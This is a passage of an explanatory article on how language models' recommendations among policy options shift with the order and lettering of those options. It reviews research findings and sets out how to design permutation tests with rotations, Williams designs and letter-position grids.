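# Option-order and position bias in AI rankings of policy alternatives

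## What option-order and label bias is, and why it can be tested without an answer key

Option-order bias is a fault in how language models choose from lists. A language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. People often give it a few alternatives and ask which is best. The model has an option-order bias if its answer depends on where an alternative appears in the list, and a label bias if its answer depends on the letter, number or name in front of the alternative. In both cases, the wording of the alternatives themselves stays the same.

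This matters for policy advice because policies are usually listed in an arbitrary order, such as the order in which someone thought of them or copied them from a briefing paper. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) make the same point about software agents, which receive options in whatever order a web page or tool list has, and add that anyone who controls the order can steer the answer. They also found the bias in a recent closed-source model, GPT-6 Luna. The model repeats its answer when it receives an identical request, but shuffling the options changed 13.2% of its answers on average over five sets of test questions. Those were mostly classification and exam questions, so the result may not carry over to policy choices, which researchers have begun to examine separately. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*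 (2026), for example, reversed the A/B display of policy choices that Chilean, French and Brazilian respondents had faced.

### Four ways to regulate a frontier developer

Suppose an official wants advice on regulating frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. She has four options. Under licensing (L), a developer needs a regulator's permission before it deploys a model. Under mandatory incident reporting (R), it may deploy freely but must tell the regulator about serious failures. Strict liability (S) makes it pay for harm its models cause, whether or not anyone can prove negligence. Voluntary commitments (V) are public promises with no legal penalty behind them. She writes this prompt:

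> A national government wants to reduce the risk of serious harm from frontier AI systems. Which one of these policies should it adopt? Answer with one letter.
>
> A. Licensing before deployment
> B. Mandatory incident reporting
> C. Strict liability
> D. Voluntary commitments

A colleague sends the same question with licensing moved to the bottom, which shifts every other option up a line. The table gives invented probabilities for each letter under both orderings.

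| Label | First ordering | Probability (invented) | Second ordering | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Licensing (L) | 0.41 | Incident reporting (R) | 0.45 |
| B | Incident reporting (R) | 0.37 | Strict liability (S) | 0.14 |
| C | Strict liability (S) | 0.15 | Voluntary commitments (V) | 0.06 |
| D | Voluntary commitments (V) | 0.07 | Licensing (L) | 0.35 |

The AI recommends licensing to the official and incident reporting to her colleague, and neither has any reason to suspect a problem. A *flip* is a change in the chosen option when only the order of the options has changed.

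Both of them received the letter A, but it stood for a different policy in each list, so a tester who compared only the letters would wrongly record agreement. Had the colleague's answer been D, the letter would have changed but the advice would have stayed the same. An *option* is the policy itself, identified by what it says. Its *label* is the letter, number or name the prompt attaches to it, and an *ordering* is one arrangement of the same options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) counts flips by the option's text to avoid these errors.

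### How the answer comes out

A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called the temperature controls how it picks one. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable token nearly every time. At temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the first prompt above would return licensing in about 41 runs out of 100 (on the invented figures). Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, saw occasional variation even at temperature 0 in all three models they tried. A different answer after the options are reordered is therefore not yet evidence of an order effect. The tester also has to resend the identical prompt and see how often the answer changes, which is the *repeat disagreement*.

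What counts as "the answer" depends on the format. The official's prompt asks for a lettered choice, where the model replies with one label. If the tester has access to the token probabilities, she can do as Huang and colleagues do, and rescale the probabilities of the four letters so that they add up to 1:

P(A) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

and likewise for B, C and D. The letter with the largest share is the answer. Some commercial models return only text, in which case she reads the letter off the reply, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, did with gpt-3.5-turbo.

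She could also put two options side by side and ask for the better one. Four policies make six pairs, and each pair can be shown in two orders, so a full comparison takes twelve prompts. Yin and colleagues used this method with résumés and with paint colours for a child's room, showing every pair in both orders.

A full ranking lists the options from best to worst, and four options can be ranked in 24 ways. Changing the order in which the prompt lists the options can swap second and third place without changing the winner, which matters to an official who is considering a fallback plan.

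The last format, a free-text recommendation, is probably the closest to how an official would use a model, which is to have it write a memo. The memo may not contain an option label, so someone has to read it and decide which option it recommends. This can be unclear, for example if the memo proposes licensing for the largest developers and incident reporting for everyone else. The order of the options in the prompt can still affect the memo.

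### Letter or place

*Label preference is* a model's tendency to choose a given label regardless of which option carries it, and *position preference* is its tendency to choose a given place in the list regardless of which option is there. In an ordinary list nobody can tell them apart, because A always comes first. Either preference could have caused the invented flip from licensing to incident reporting.

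Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, so that each of the four letters was correct 250 times. The model llama-30B answered A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. It favoured either the letter A or the first position, but we can't tell which from these percentages.

To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues changed the prompt in two ways. In one version they scrambled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and in the other they removed the letters and had the model select an option by its text. In the official's prompt, scrambling might put "C. Licensing before deployment" on the first line and "A. Strict liability" on the third. A model that prefers the label A would then choose strict liability, while a model that prefers the first position would still choose licensing.

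Zheng and colleagues found that scrambling made little difference, while removing the letters notably reduced the bias in most of the 20 models. They concluded that the letters were a primary source of the bias and that the effect of position varied irregularly from model to model. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the balance between the two effects may well be different now. The distinction is secondary for someone deciding whether to trust one recommendation, since either preference can flip it. It becomes important when she tries to fix the problem, because deleting the letters does not remove a preference for the first line.

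### Ballots and surveys

Researchers studied order effects in people for decades before they looked for them in language models. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021) found signs of an advantage for first-listed candidates in 86% of 84 tests. In the 2016 presidential race, being listed first gained Donald Trump 1.7 percentage points and Hillary Clinton 1.5. The article discloses that one co-author's state senate campaign had paid two of the others, but the article's result agrees with most of the older studies it reviews. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used California's randomised ballots and found fewer such effects, a difference that MacInnis and colleagues attribute to data-entry errors and a missing control for party registration. In opinion surveys, order effects more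 often favour the last answer than the first and are generally modest, according to the literature cited in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026).

People also show order bias when choosing between proposals for AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave 14,239 respondents in seven countries nine pairs of hypothetical proposals each. The proposals varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company authority, and national or international rules. Respondents chose the first-listed proposal 55.8% of the time, 11.6 points more often than the second. This gap was nearly as large as the biggest effect of the proposals' content, a gap of about 12 points between safety and innovation. The order bias did not distort comparisons between features, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions.

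New Hampshire's Supreme Court received an expert report based on part of the ballot research and later required the state to rotate candidates' names. The court did not have to know which candidates deserved to win, because a candidate's place on the ballot has no bearing on who should hold office.

### The missing answer key

The same reasoning applies to testing policy advice. If the government adopts incident reporting, it will see some of what follows, but it will never see how the same country would have fared in the same years under licensing. Without that comparison, nobody can mark the model's recommendation right or wrong in advance or, for the most part, afterwards.

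Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, devised a general method for situations like this. It starts from a rule about the world: whenever some inputs stand in a relation P, their true answers must stand in a relation Q, even if nobody knows what those answers are. The tester then checks whether the outputs of the model, f, obey the same rule:

P(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂))

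Suppose an official asks a model the same question twice, with the same policy options in two arbitrary orders. The same option should win both times. If the model picks licensing under one order and incident reporting under the other, at least one of the answers is wrong, though the test cannot show which. Software engineers call this general technique metamorphic testing. They check a relation between several runs of a program because they have no way to check a single run.

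A tester can be much weaker than the system being tested, as an experiment in chess shows. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game, as a beginner can see. Fluri and colleagues took 200,000 such positions and compared how Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, evaluated the equivalent boards. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. The researchers did not need to know the right evaluation of any position to find these inconsistencies.

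An *option permutation test* is the version for lists: ask the same question under several orderings and compare which option wins. Huang and colleagues define a stricter standard, order invariance. Write R(x, q, σ) for the probabilities that a decision procedure gives the options, where x is the background information, q the question and σ the ordering. The procedure is order-invariant if

R(x, q, σ) = R(x, q, σ′)

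for every x and q and every pair of orderings. All the probabilities have to match, so a count of flips is a coarser check. Suppose licensing had dropped from 0.41 to 0.35 (both invented) and no rival had overtaken it. The tester would have seen no flip, although the ordering had moved the model.

Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists. A sceptic could object that there is no single correct way to regulate AI, only ways that suit some people's values better than others'. I don't think...

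there is a right answer to find, such a sceptic might say. The argument for the test survives this. It needs only the premise that a policy's merits, by whatever standard the official holds, do not include the line on which somebody typed it.

### Ties, passes and lists that mean something

Ties are a more serious objection to the argument. If licensing and incident reporting are equally good, choosing whichever comes first is harmless, because neither answer is wrong. Yin and colleagues distinguish this harmless tie-breaking from real distortion, where the order overrides a preference the model has. In their example, option *a* has a value of 5.0, option *b* has a value of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, the first option always wins and the model looks indifferent. Adding random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first option's value, as a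 stand-in for a higher temperature, makes the preference visible: *b* wins 62.5% of the time across the two orders.

The paint colours gave a similar result. At temperature 0, the models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) chose the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and quality level. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. Yin and colleagues had picked pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so these results are little guide to how common the problem is. They do show that a model whose answer flips at temperature 0 may either have a preference or have none. Even a tie is worth knowing about for the official, because it means the model named one policy the winner when it had no preference between the two.

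Passing an option permutation test proves much less than failing one. A model that always recommended voluntary commitments, regardless of the country, the risk or the order of the options, would pass every such test. Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a model completely just because it passes simple checks. Ok and colleagues point out that a model's answer never flips when it consistently chooses the same wrong option, a pattern they also measured on benchmarks with known answers.

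The argument also fails if the order carries meaning. Suppose the official writes "in order of the minister's priority" above her list. A model that then gives more weight to the first option is using information she supplied, so a flip after shuffling is not an error. The same is true of a list of steps, such as incident reporting this year and licensing the next, because rearranging them changes the policy. An option that reads "as above, but only for the largest developers" also depends on order, though this is easier to miss. The tester has to rewrite it to stand on its own before shuffling the list.

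Unstated meaning is harder to rule out. People do sometimes put their favourite first, and a model that learned from human writing could treat the top line as a hint about what the official wants. She can prevent this by stating in the prompt that the options appear in random order. If the answer still flips, such a hint can't justify the change.

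## Why models prefer a letter or a place in the list

For a recommendation to flip, the model must favour some letter or place, and two of the options must be close enough for that preference to decide between them. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, express this as a formula for a choice between two options. Suppose the two are licensing and incident reporting. Let θ be licensing's lead on content alone (negative if incident reporting is ahead), and let β be the bonus for whichever option comes first (negative if the model favours the second). The log-odds of licensing, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by its rival's, are then

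2θ + 2β when licensing comes first

2θ − 2β when licensing comes second

Swapping the two options moves the bonus β from one option to the other but doesn't change the lead θ. A model that must name one option and picks the more probable one will therefore change its choice exactly when β is larger than θ in absolute value.

The invented figures for the official's four policies follow the same pattern. They fit a model that gives incident reporting 1.15 times the weight of licensing on content, and gives the top line 1.27 times the weight of the second line and 1.12 times the weight of the fourth. In the first ordering, licensing is on the top line and beats incident reporting by 1.27/1.15, or about 1.1 to 1 (0.41 to 0.37). In the second, incident reporting is on the top line and licensing on the bottom, so incident reporting wins by 1.15 × 1.12, or about 1.29 to 1 (0.45 to 0.35). This imaginary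 model slightly favours incident reporting on content, yet it recommended licensing to the official. Some fit of this kind always exists with so few figures, so the example illustrates the formula but isn't evidence for it.

### The letter A or the first line

Zheng and colleagues scrambled and then deleted the letters to separate label preference from position preference. To measure how much the letter of the correct answer matters, they grouped the questions by that letter and calculated the share the model got right in each group. Their measure is the standard deviation of these shares, which is zero if the letter makes no difference.

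For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the spread was 5.5 percentage points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 with no letters. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the figures were 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. If the model preferred the second line, scrambling the letters would distribute that preference across all four letters, and the spread would no longer reflect it. The spread hardly changed, which suggests that the bias came from the letters, and for this model the bias nearly disappeared without them.

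Removing the option letters reduced the bias in Llama-30B, vicuna-v1.3-33B and falcon-40B, but the remaining bias was still pronounced. Two Llama 2 models became slightly more biased on MMLU and ARC without the letters, perhaps because their preferences for letters and for places had partly offset each other.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran the scrambling test on open models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and phi families. They moved whole lines, letters included, so a list might open with C. The change in bias varied so widely from model to model that they called the test inconclusive. It could not rule out a preference for certain places in the list.

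They then replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no natural order, such as § and a Cyrillic letter, and shuffled either the symbols alone or the option texts alone. They ran this on three MMLU subjects, after rewriting by hand any option that depended on its place, such as "all of the above". The models still favoured some symbols over others, and shuffling changed the bias in ways the researchers could not predict. They concluded that they could not measure how much each source contributed or explain why either arises.

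Another of their experiments does support the idea that models prefer certain letters. They kept the usual prompt, including the letters, but took the model's answer from the probability of each option's text rather than its letter. The bias shrank on both MMLU and ARC. The model still read the letters but didn't have to write one, so a good part of the letter preference seems to arise when the model writes its answer. This also makes the earlier result harder to interpret, because deleting the letters had forced the models to answer with the option's text.

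Zheng and colleagues found that models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, did not share a pattern of label preferences. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the preferences come from exam questions in the training data, where some letters may be correct more often than others. Alzahrani and colleagues found that preferences also differed between the base and chat versions of one model. Llama-2-7B scored 66.4% on MMLU when they put every correct answer at A, but 23.4%, slightly worse than guessing, when they put every correct answer at D. The chat version scored only 30.8% with the answers at A and did best, at 69.4%, with the answers at B.

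The preference is steadier within a single model. Zheng and colleagues found that llama-30B leaned towards A and B across several benchmarks, and gpt-3.5-turbo towards C and B. But adding five worked examples to the top of the prompt turned llama-30B's aversion to C into a preference for it. An official who measures a model's bias and then adds worked examples to her prompt may therefore change that bias.

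These experiments are dated, since they used models from 2024 or earlier. Ok and colleagues revisited label preference in October 2026 with 41 open models from seven families, including Qwen3 and Gemma 2. They estimated each model's preference for each letter from 5% of the questions and found that its answers to the flipping questions among the rest leaned towards the letters it was estimated to prefer. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the median match on four-option questions was 0.87, and it dropped to −0.10 when the researchers reassigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters. However, A was always on the first line of their prompts, so the models may have preferred the letter, the line or both.

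### Reading order

A preference for places needs a different explanation, and one candidate is how attention works. Attention is the step in which a language model draws on information from other tokens while processing one token. In the design that Zheng and colleagues describe as dominant, attention is causal, meaning that a token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it.

In the official's prompt, only the question comes before the licensing line, so the model processes that line without using the other policies. Voluntary commitments come last, so the model's processing of that line can depend on all three other policies. If the colleague moves licensing to the bottom, the same words produce a different internal representation because the other three policies now precede them. The model answers after the end of the list, so it can draw on every line, but it processed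 the earlier lines with less context than the later ones.

Ok and colleagues account for this in their prompts. For reading-comprehension questions, they put the passage before the options so that the model can use the passage while processing the options. They cite *Lost in the Prompt Order*, a 2026 paper on the limitations of causal attention by two of the three researchers.

Causal attention explains how the order of options can matter, but it does not predict which position a model will favour. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, all with causal attention, and the bias that remained after they removed the option letters still varied irregularly between models and tasks. Yin and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of bias. The one they study is a preference for an option because of its place in a list. In the other, attention and the encoding of token positions make a model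 favour certain parts of its input, whatever they contain.

An engineer could test the explanation by altering a model so that it processes each option without information from the others. If most flips then disappeared, causal attention would be a main cause. If they continued, the next possible cause to test would be the position numbers that mark each token's place. A tester who sees only the answers or the letter probabilities cannot tell these causes apart. Ok and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, which describes the effects of option order without identifying the mechanism inside the model.

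### Close options

The evidence is better on which questions flip. Ok and colleagues took each question in its original order and measured the gap between the probabilities of the two leading letters. In the official's first prompt, this gap would be 0.41 − 0.37 = 0.04 (invented figures). They then reordered the options and checked whether the questions that flipped had started with a small gap.

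They report the result as an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen flipping question has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the gap separates the two groups perfectly. The median AUC across model-benchmark pairs was 0.85.

Part of this could be circular, because the answer under the original order helps to decide whether a question counts as flipping. Ok and colleagues left that answer out and counted a question as flipping only if the answers under the remaining orderings disagreed with each other. On benchmarks with at least three options, the AUC was still 0.82. Among questions that a model got wrong under every ordering, the gap still separated those where the wrong answer changed with the order from those where it stayed the same, with an AUC of 0.76. The gap therefore reflects more than whether the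 model knows the answer.

More accurate models flip less. The Spearman correlation between flip rate and accuracy, which compares two rankings and equals −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, was −0.95. Some of this is arithmetic. Only one option is correct, so a question whose answer changes must receive at least one wrong answer, which limits the flip rate to

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

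where K is the number of options and also the number of orderings tested. A model with 90% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on 40% of them at most. At 75% accuracy or below, this limit reaches 100% and restricts nothing, yet the correlation among such four-option cases was still −0.88.

These are associations; Ok and colleagues do not claim that uncertainty inside the model causes the flips, although that is the natural reading and agrees with the formula at the start of this section. The gap is the more useful of the two measurements for policy advice, because nobody can calculate a model's accuracy on a question with no answer key.

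### Breaking a tie or overriding a preference

Yin and colleagues sort a model's preferences between two options into three types, to distinguish harmless tie-breaking from real distortion. They present the two options in each order equally often, first at temperature 0 and then at temperature 1.

| Type of preference for *a* over *b* | Temperature 0, both orders together | Temperature 1, both orders together |
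|---|---|---|
| Robust | *a* wins nearly always | *a* wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | each wins about half the time | *a* wins more than half the time |
| Indifferent | each wins about half the time | each wins half the time |

Their example, in which *a* is worth 5.0, *b* is worth 5.1 and first place adds 0.2, describes a fragile preference for *b*. With noise between −0.4 and 0.4 added, *a* wins from first place whenever the noise is above −0.1, which happens 62.5% of the time. Option *b* wins from first place whenever the noise is above −0.3, which happens 87.5% of the time. The model still favours the first option in both orders, but *b* wins from first place more often. If *b* were worth 5.3, it would win at temperature 0 from either place, and the preference would be robust.

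The method can more easily show a preference than rule one out. If *a* wins 51% of the time at temperature 1, a tester needs thousands of runs to tell this from an even split.

Yin and colleagues found distortion as well as ties. In one comparison of two résumés, a model chose one 1.5 times as often as the other at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the order decided the outcome. Ok and colleagues give an example of distortion that is easy to check. They asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model, what type of energy a radiator gives off, and it answered A under all four orderings. "Heat" was listed first in only one of them. In the other three, the model chose whichever of "electrical", "solar" and "light" was listed first. It gave "heat" probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 in those orderings, and gave all the rest to the option at A.

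Yin and colleagues also found that the favoured place depended on how good the options were. They sorted résumés for four professions, as well as paint colours, into four tiers (Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak) and checked that models chose items from each tier more often than items from the tier below. When two options from the same tier competed, the models tended to pick the first if the tier was high and the second if it was low. The tier at which this preference switched varied; with résumés, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first place only in the top tier, while Llama 3 8B favoured it in the top two.

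Lists of three showed a broadly similar shift towards later places, with some odd results. In the third tier at temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour. Llama 3 8B never chose the middle colour in the second tier, and picked the first and last equally often.

Yin and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the results for pairs. A model may compare each option with a standard learned from its training data and then exaggerate the difference, so that a good first option looks better than it is and a poor one looks worse. They admit that this does not explain why models prefer the middle of three options. All three models are now old, so newer ones may not show the same pattern.

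### Recent models on close judgements

Newer models still change their pick when the order is reversed if the options are close. In April 2026, LechMazur (2026) announced a benchmark on X in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. Models may decline to pick a winner, and the flip rate covers only the pairs where they pick one. The median model flipped on 45% of these pairs, and GPT-5.4 flipped most often, at 66%. On average, the models picked the version they saw first 63% of the time.

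Some of these flips may have happened only because a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. The benchmark is one person's project, which he built because GPT-5.4's flips had annoyed him in everyday use. He chose nearly identical texts, which makes the test severe. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but it gave a usable verdict on only 55% of the cases.

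Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured how much the closeness of the options affects the flip rate. They used 200 texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays with human grades. Six models judged pairs of texts in both orders. The table gives the flip rate for the quarter of pairs that people had rated closest together and the quarter they had rated farthest apart. It also gives the share of flips in which the model favoured the text shown first.

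| Model | School texts: flips, closest / farthest | School texts: flips favouring first | Essays: flips, closest / farthest | Essays: flips favouring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% / 10% | 61% | 26% / 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% / 4% | 97% | 38% / 16% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30% / 8% | 89% | 35% / 6% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% / 3% | 89% | 23% / 6% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% / 54% | 100% | 81% / 47% | 100% |
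| Gemma-3-12B | 43% / 4% | 99% | 22% / 5% | 86% |

Every model flipped more on the close pairs. More surprisingly, when GPT-5.4-mini flipped, it nearly always favoured the first text on school texts and the second on essays, and three of the other five models reversed in the same way. This would fit the quality effect that Yin and colleagues found if the models rate student essays as weaker, but that is a guess, and the two tasks also required different judgements. Whatever the cause, a tester cannot use results on one kind of material to predict which place a model will favour on another.

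Zhang and colleagues had three models judge pairs of summaries in both orders, at temperature 0 and with ties allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict with the order in 908 cases. In 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini had 329 such cases, also mostly favouring the second place. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with a much weaker lean.

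Their estimates of β were −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the last is too close to zero to establish a bias. By the formula, if two summaries are equally good and the model does not call a tie, the odds of it choosing the second are about 110 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The strength of the bias therefore varies greatly between models on the same task. The two models with a clear bias both favoured the second position, whereas most of LechMazur's models favoured the first.

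Brocai and Becker argue that critics make too much of flips on close pairs, because a sensible judge should choose almost at random between nearly equal texts. They add that such errors largely average out when one builds a ranking from many comparisons. Their data give this some support. Across twelve combinations of model and material, consistency on the farthest pairs correlated with ranking accuracy (0.90), while consistency on the closest pairs showed no clear relation to it (0.25).

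The formula supports them up to a point. A flip happens only if the lead is smaller than the bonus, so the loss from a wrong choice, by the model's own estimate, is never larger than the bonus. That limit is reassuring for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but much less so for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose bonus is large enough to override a substantial lead.

### Why policy choices may be close

Policy choices probably resemble these close judgements more than they resemble exam questions, judging by how people draw up the two kinds of list. An exam question has one correct option and several wrong ones, and a capable model usually rates the correct one far above the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, changed its choice on only 3.6% of the MMLU questions that Ok and colleagues gave it. An official's shortlist already excludes the hopeless options. Licensing, incident reporting and strict liability each have serious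 defenders, and which of them looks best depends on how one weighs safety against cost and delay. If the prompt does not specify those weights, a model has little reason to rate one policy far above the others.

LechMazur's rates are probably too high for policy rankings, because four policies differ far more in content than two edits of one story. A model may also have a firm leaning from its training, for example against voluntary commitments, in which case no ordering will put that option first. Even within one briefing paper, only some policy questions will have a clear favourite.

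Brocai and Becker's reassurance is also weaker here. An official who asks for one recommendation has no large set of comparisons over which the errors can average out. The stakes can also be high when the model gives two options similar probabilities. It may rate licensing and incident reporting almost equally, but licensing will stop some AI systems before deployment, while incident reporting will reveal their failures afterwards.

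## Designing a permutation test for a set of policy options

To run an option permutation test, the tester prepares the option texts, chooses the orderings, varies the labels separately from the positions, sends the prompts under fixed conditions, and records which policy each answer refers to. A mistake in the first three steps usually means running the whole test again.

### Making the options movable

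The tester first rewrites any option that refers to another by its letter or position, such as "unlike Option A" or "a stricter version of the above", so that it names the policy instead. "None of these" has the same problem and can be replaced with "adopt no new policy".

The options should also be similar in length and detail. A briefing paper might spend a paragraph on licensing and five words on voluntary commitments. If the longer description makes a model prefer licensing, reordering won't expose this, because the description moves with the option. The official could give each of her four policies one sentence of 11 to 14 words:

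- Developers need a regulator's permission before they deploy a frontier model.
- Developers must report serious failures of a frontier model to a regulator.
- Developers pay for harm a frontier model causes, with no need to prove negligence.
- Developers make public promises about a frontier model, with no legal penalty.

Differences can also arise by accident. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 224 scenarios that measure a model's cultural values, each with two defensible courses of action. They later found that the second course was longer on average (73 characters against 68) and contained nearly twice as many hedging phrases.

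The question should not name one of the options. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports that models leaned towards the statement containing a term named in the question. This bias averaged 0.08, compared with 0.05 for the bias towards the second statement. The statements were about stories, so the size may differ for policies, but "Which of these policies should the government adopt?" is safer than "Is licensing the best of these policies?"

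Some lists have a natural order, such as fines of 1%, 3% and 5% of turnover. Shuffling them makes the list harder to read, and a model that changes its answer may be reacting to that difficulty rather than to the options' positions. If the tester only reverses the list, both versions look natural, but the 3% fine stays in the middle, so she can't tell whether the model prefers moderate fines or the middle position. A reasonable compromise is to test the list in both natural directions and in shuffled orders, and report the two sets of results separately. If the same option wins in every order, the choice between the two methods doesn't change which option ranks first.

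### Choosing the orderings

Four policies have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and K policies have K!. The table abbreviates the official's policies as L (licensing), R (incident reporting), S (strict liability) and V (voluntary commitments).

| Design | Orderings | Lines each policy occupies | L comes before R in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orderings | All 24 | Every line, 6 times | 12 of 24 |
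| Rotations | LRSV, VLRS, SVLR, RSVL | Every line, once | 3 of 4 |
| Rotations and their reversals | The four rotations, plus VSRL, SRLV, RLVS, LVSR | Every line, twice | 4 of 8 |
| Neighbour-balanced set | LRVS, RSLV, SVRL, VLSR | Every line, once | 2 of 4 |
| Reversal alone | LRSV, VSRL | Two lines only | 1 of 2 |
| Random sample of four | Any 4 of the 24 | Varies | Varies |

A *balanced set of orderings* is one in which every option appears in every position equally often. Rotation produces such a set with few orderings. The tester repeatedly moves the bottom option to the top, stopping when the next move would restore the original order. Ok and colleagues use rotations for most of their experiments. If a model always chooses the same policy, its choices fall once on each position, so any unevenness in the positions it chooses must come from questions where its answer changed.

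A weakness of rotations is that they keep the policies in the same circular sequence. Licensing is directly above incident reporting in three of the four orderings, and incident reporting is never directly above licensing. If a model ranks incident reporting lower when it comes directly after licensing, the tester will mistake this order effect for a low assessment of incident reporting itself.

There is some evidence that an option's neighbours affect how often a model picks it. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, took exam questions from MMLU and moved the wrong option most similar to the right answer. Claude 3 Haiku's selection rate for this option was 43.6% when it was next to the right answer and 33.4% when it was further away. (Accuracy was 67% in both cases, so these are presumably shares of the wrong answers.) The result comes from one old model on exam questions, but it may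 matter for policy shortlists, which often include two versions of one idea, such as licensing for all developers and licensing for only the largest.

Adding the reversals makes each policy come before every other policy half the time, but licensing and strict liability are still never adjacent. The neighbour-balanced set, which statisticians call a Williams design, solves both problems with four prompts. Each policy comes before every other policy in two orderings, and directly before it in one. A Williams design needs one ordering per option if the number of options is even, and two per option if it is odd. For five options, the tester can start with 1 2 5 3 4, make four more orderings by repeatedly raising every number by one (5 becomes 1), and then add the reverse of each of the five.

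Random samples of orderings suit lists too long for the other designs, but they are a poor choice for short lists. With four options, a random sample of four of the 24 possible orderings will put licensing in every position only about 12% of the time.

Testing more orderings uncovers more flips. Ok and colleagues ran eight open models under all 24 orderings on four sets of test questions. On average, 47.2% of questions flipped across all 24 orderings, 37.7% across the four rotations and 35.7% across four random orderings. About one in ten of the questions that were stable under the rotations flipped under another balanced set of four orderings. A flip rate therefore means little unless the tester reports how many orderings were used.

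An official checking one important recommendation should run all 24 orderings of the options, since 24 calls cost very little. For comparing models over many scenarios, a balanced set of four orderings is usually enough. The four rotations produced almost exactly the same ranking of model and benchmark combinations as the full 24.

### Moving the letters separately

Reordering the policies in an ordinary list tests for label preference and position preference together. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) placed the right answers to teacher-training questions at A, B, C and D in turn and found that some models avoided D. They note that this design can't show whether the models were avoiding the letter or the last position.

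Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, compared three kinds of reversal in multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed its answer on 24.2% of questions when the researchers reversed the letters but left each option on its line, 31.0% when they reversed the lines but kept each option's letter, and 28.8% when they reversed the options under letters in the normal order. Across PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, reversing the lines changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

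Zheng and colleagues found that the letters mattered more than position, although they measured differences in accuracy rather than changed answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) randomised letters and positions separately and also found a stronger preference for the letter A than for the first line, especially in small models. Because all of these models are old and the findings disagree, a tester has good reason to check the model she is using.

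She can do this with the following grid.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A. Licensing | B. Incident reporting | C. Strict liability | D. Voluntary commitments |
| Prompt 2 | C. Incident reporting | D. Licensing | A. Voluntary commitments | B. Strict liability |
| Prompt 3 | D. Strict liability | C. Voluntary commitments | B. Licensing | A. Incident reporting |
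| Prompt 4 | B. Voluntary commitments | A. Strict liability | D. Incident reporting | C. Licensing |

Each policy appears once on each line and once with each letter, and each letter appears once on each line. A model that always chose the letter A would pick lines 1, 3, 4 and 2, and one that always chose the first line would answer A, C, D and B. Both would recommend a different policy each time. A model that really preferred licensing would answer A, D, B and C.

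Real answers will usually mix these patterns, so the tester has to combine results from many scenarios to estimate either preference. A list that starts with C is unusual, and a model may handle it differently from a normal one. The tester should therefore use the grid to find the cause of a bias, and prompts lettered in the normal order to measure how often the official's recommendation would flip in practice.

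For an odd number of options, she can build a similar grid by moving the policies down one line and the letters down two lines with each new prompt. Any that drop off the bottom return to the top. No such grid exists for six options, but she can combine each of the six rotations of the policies with each of the six rotations of the letters, which takes 36 prompts.

### Crossing order, wording and label in a yes/no question

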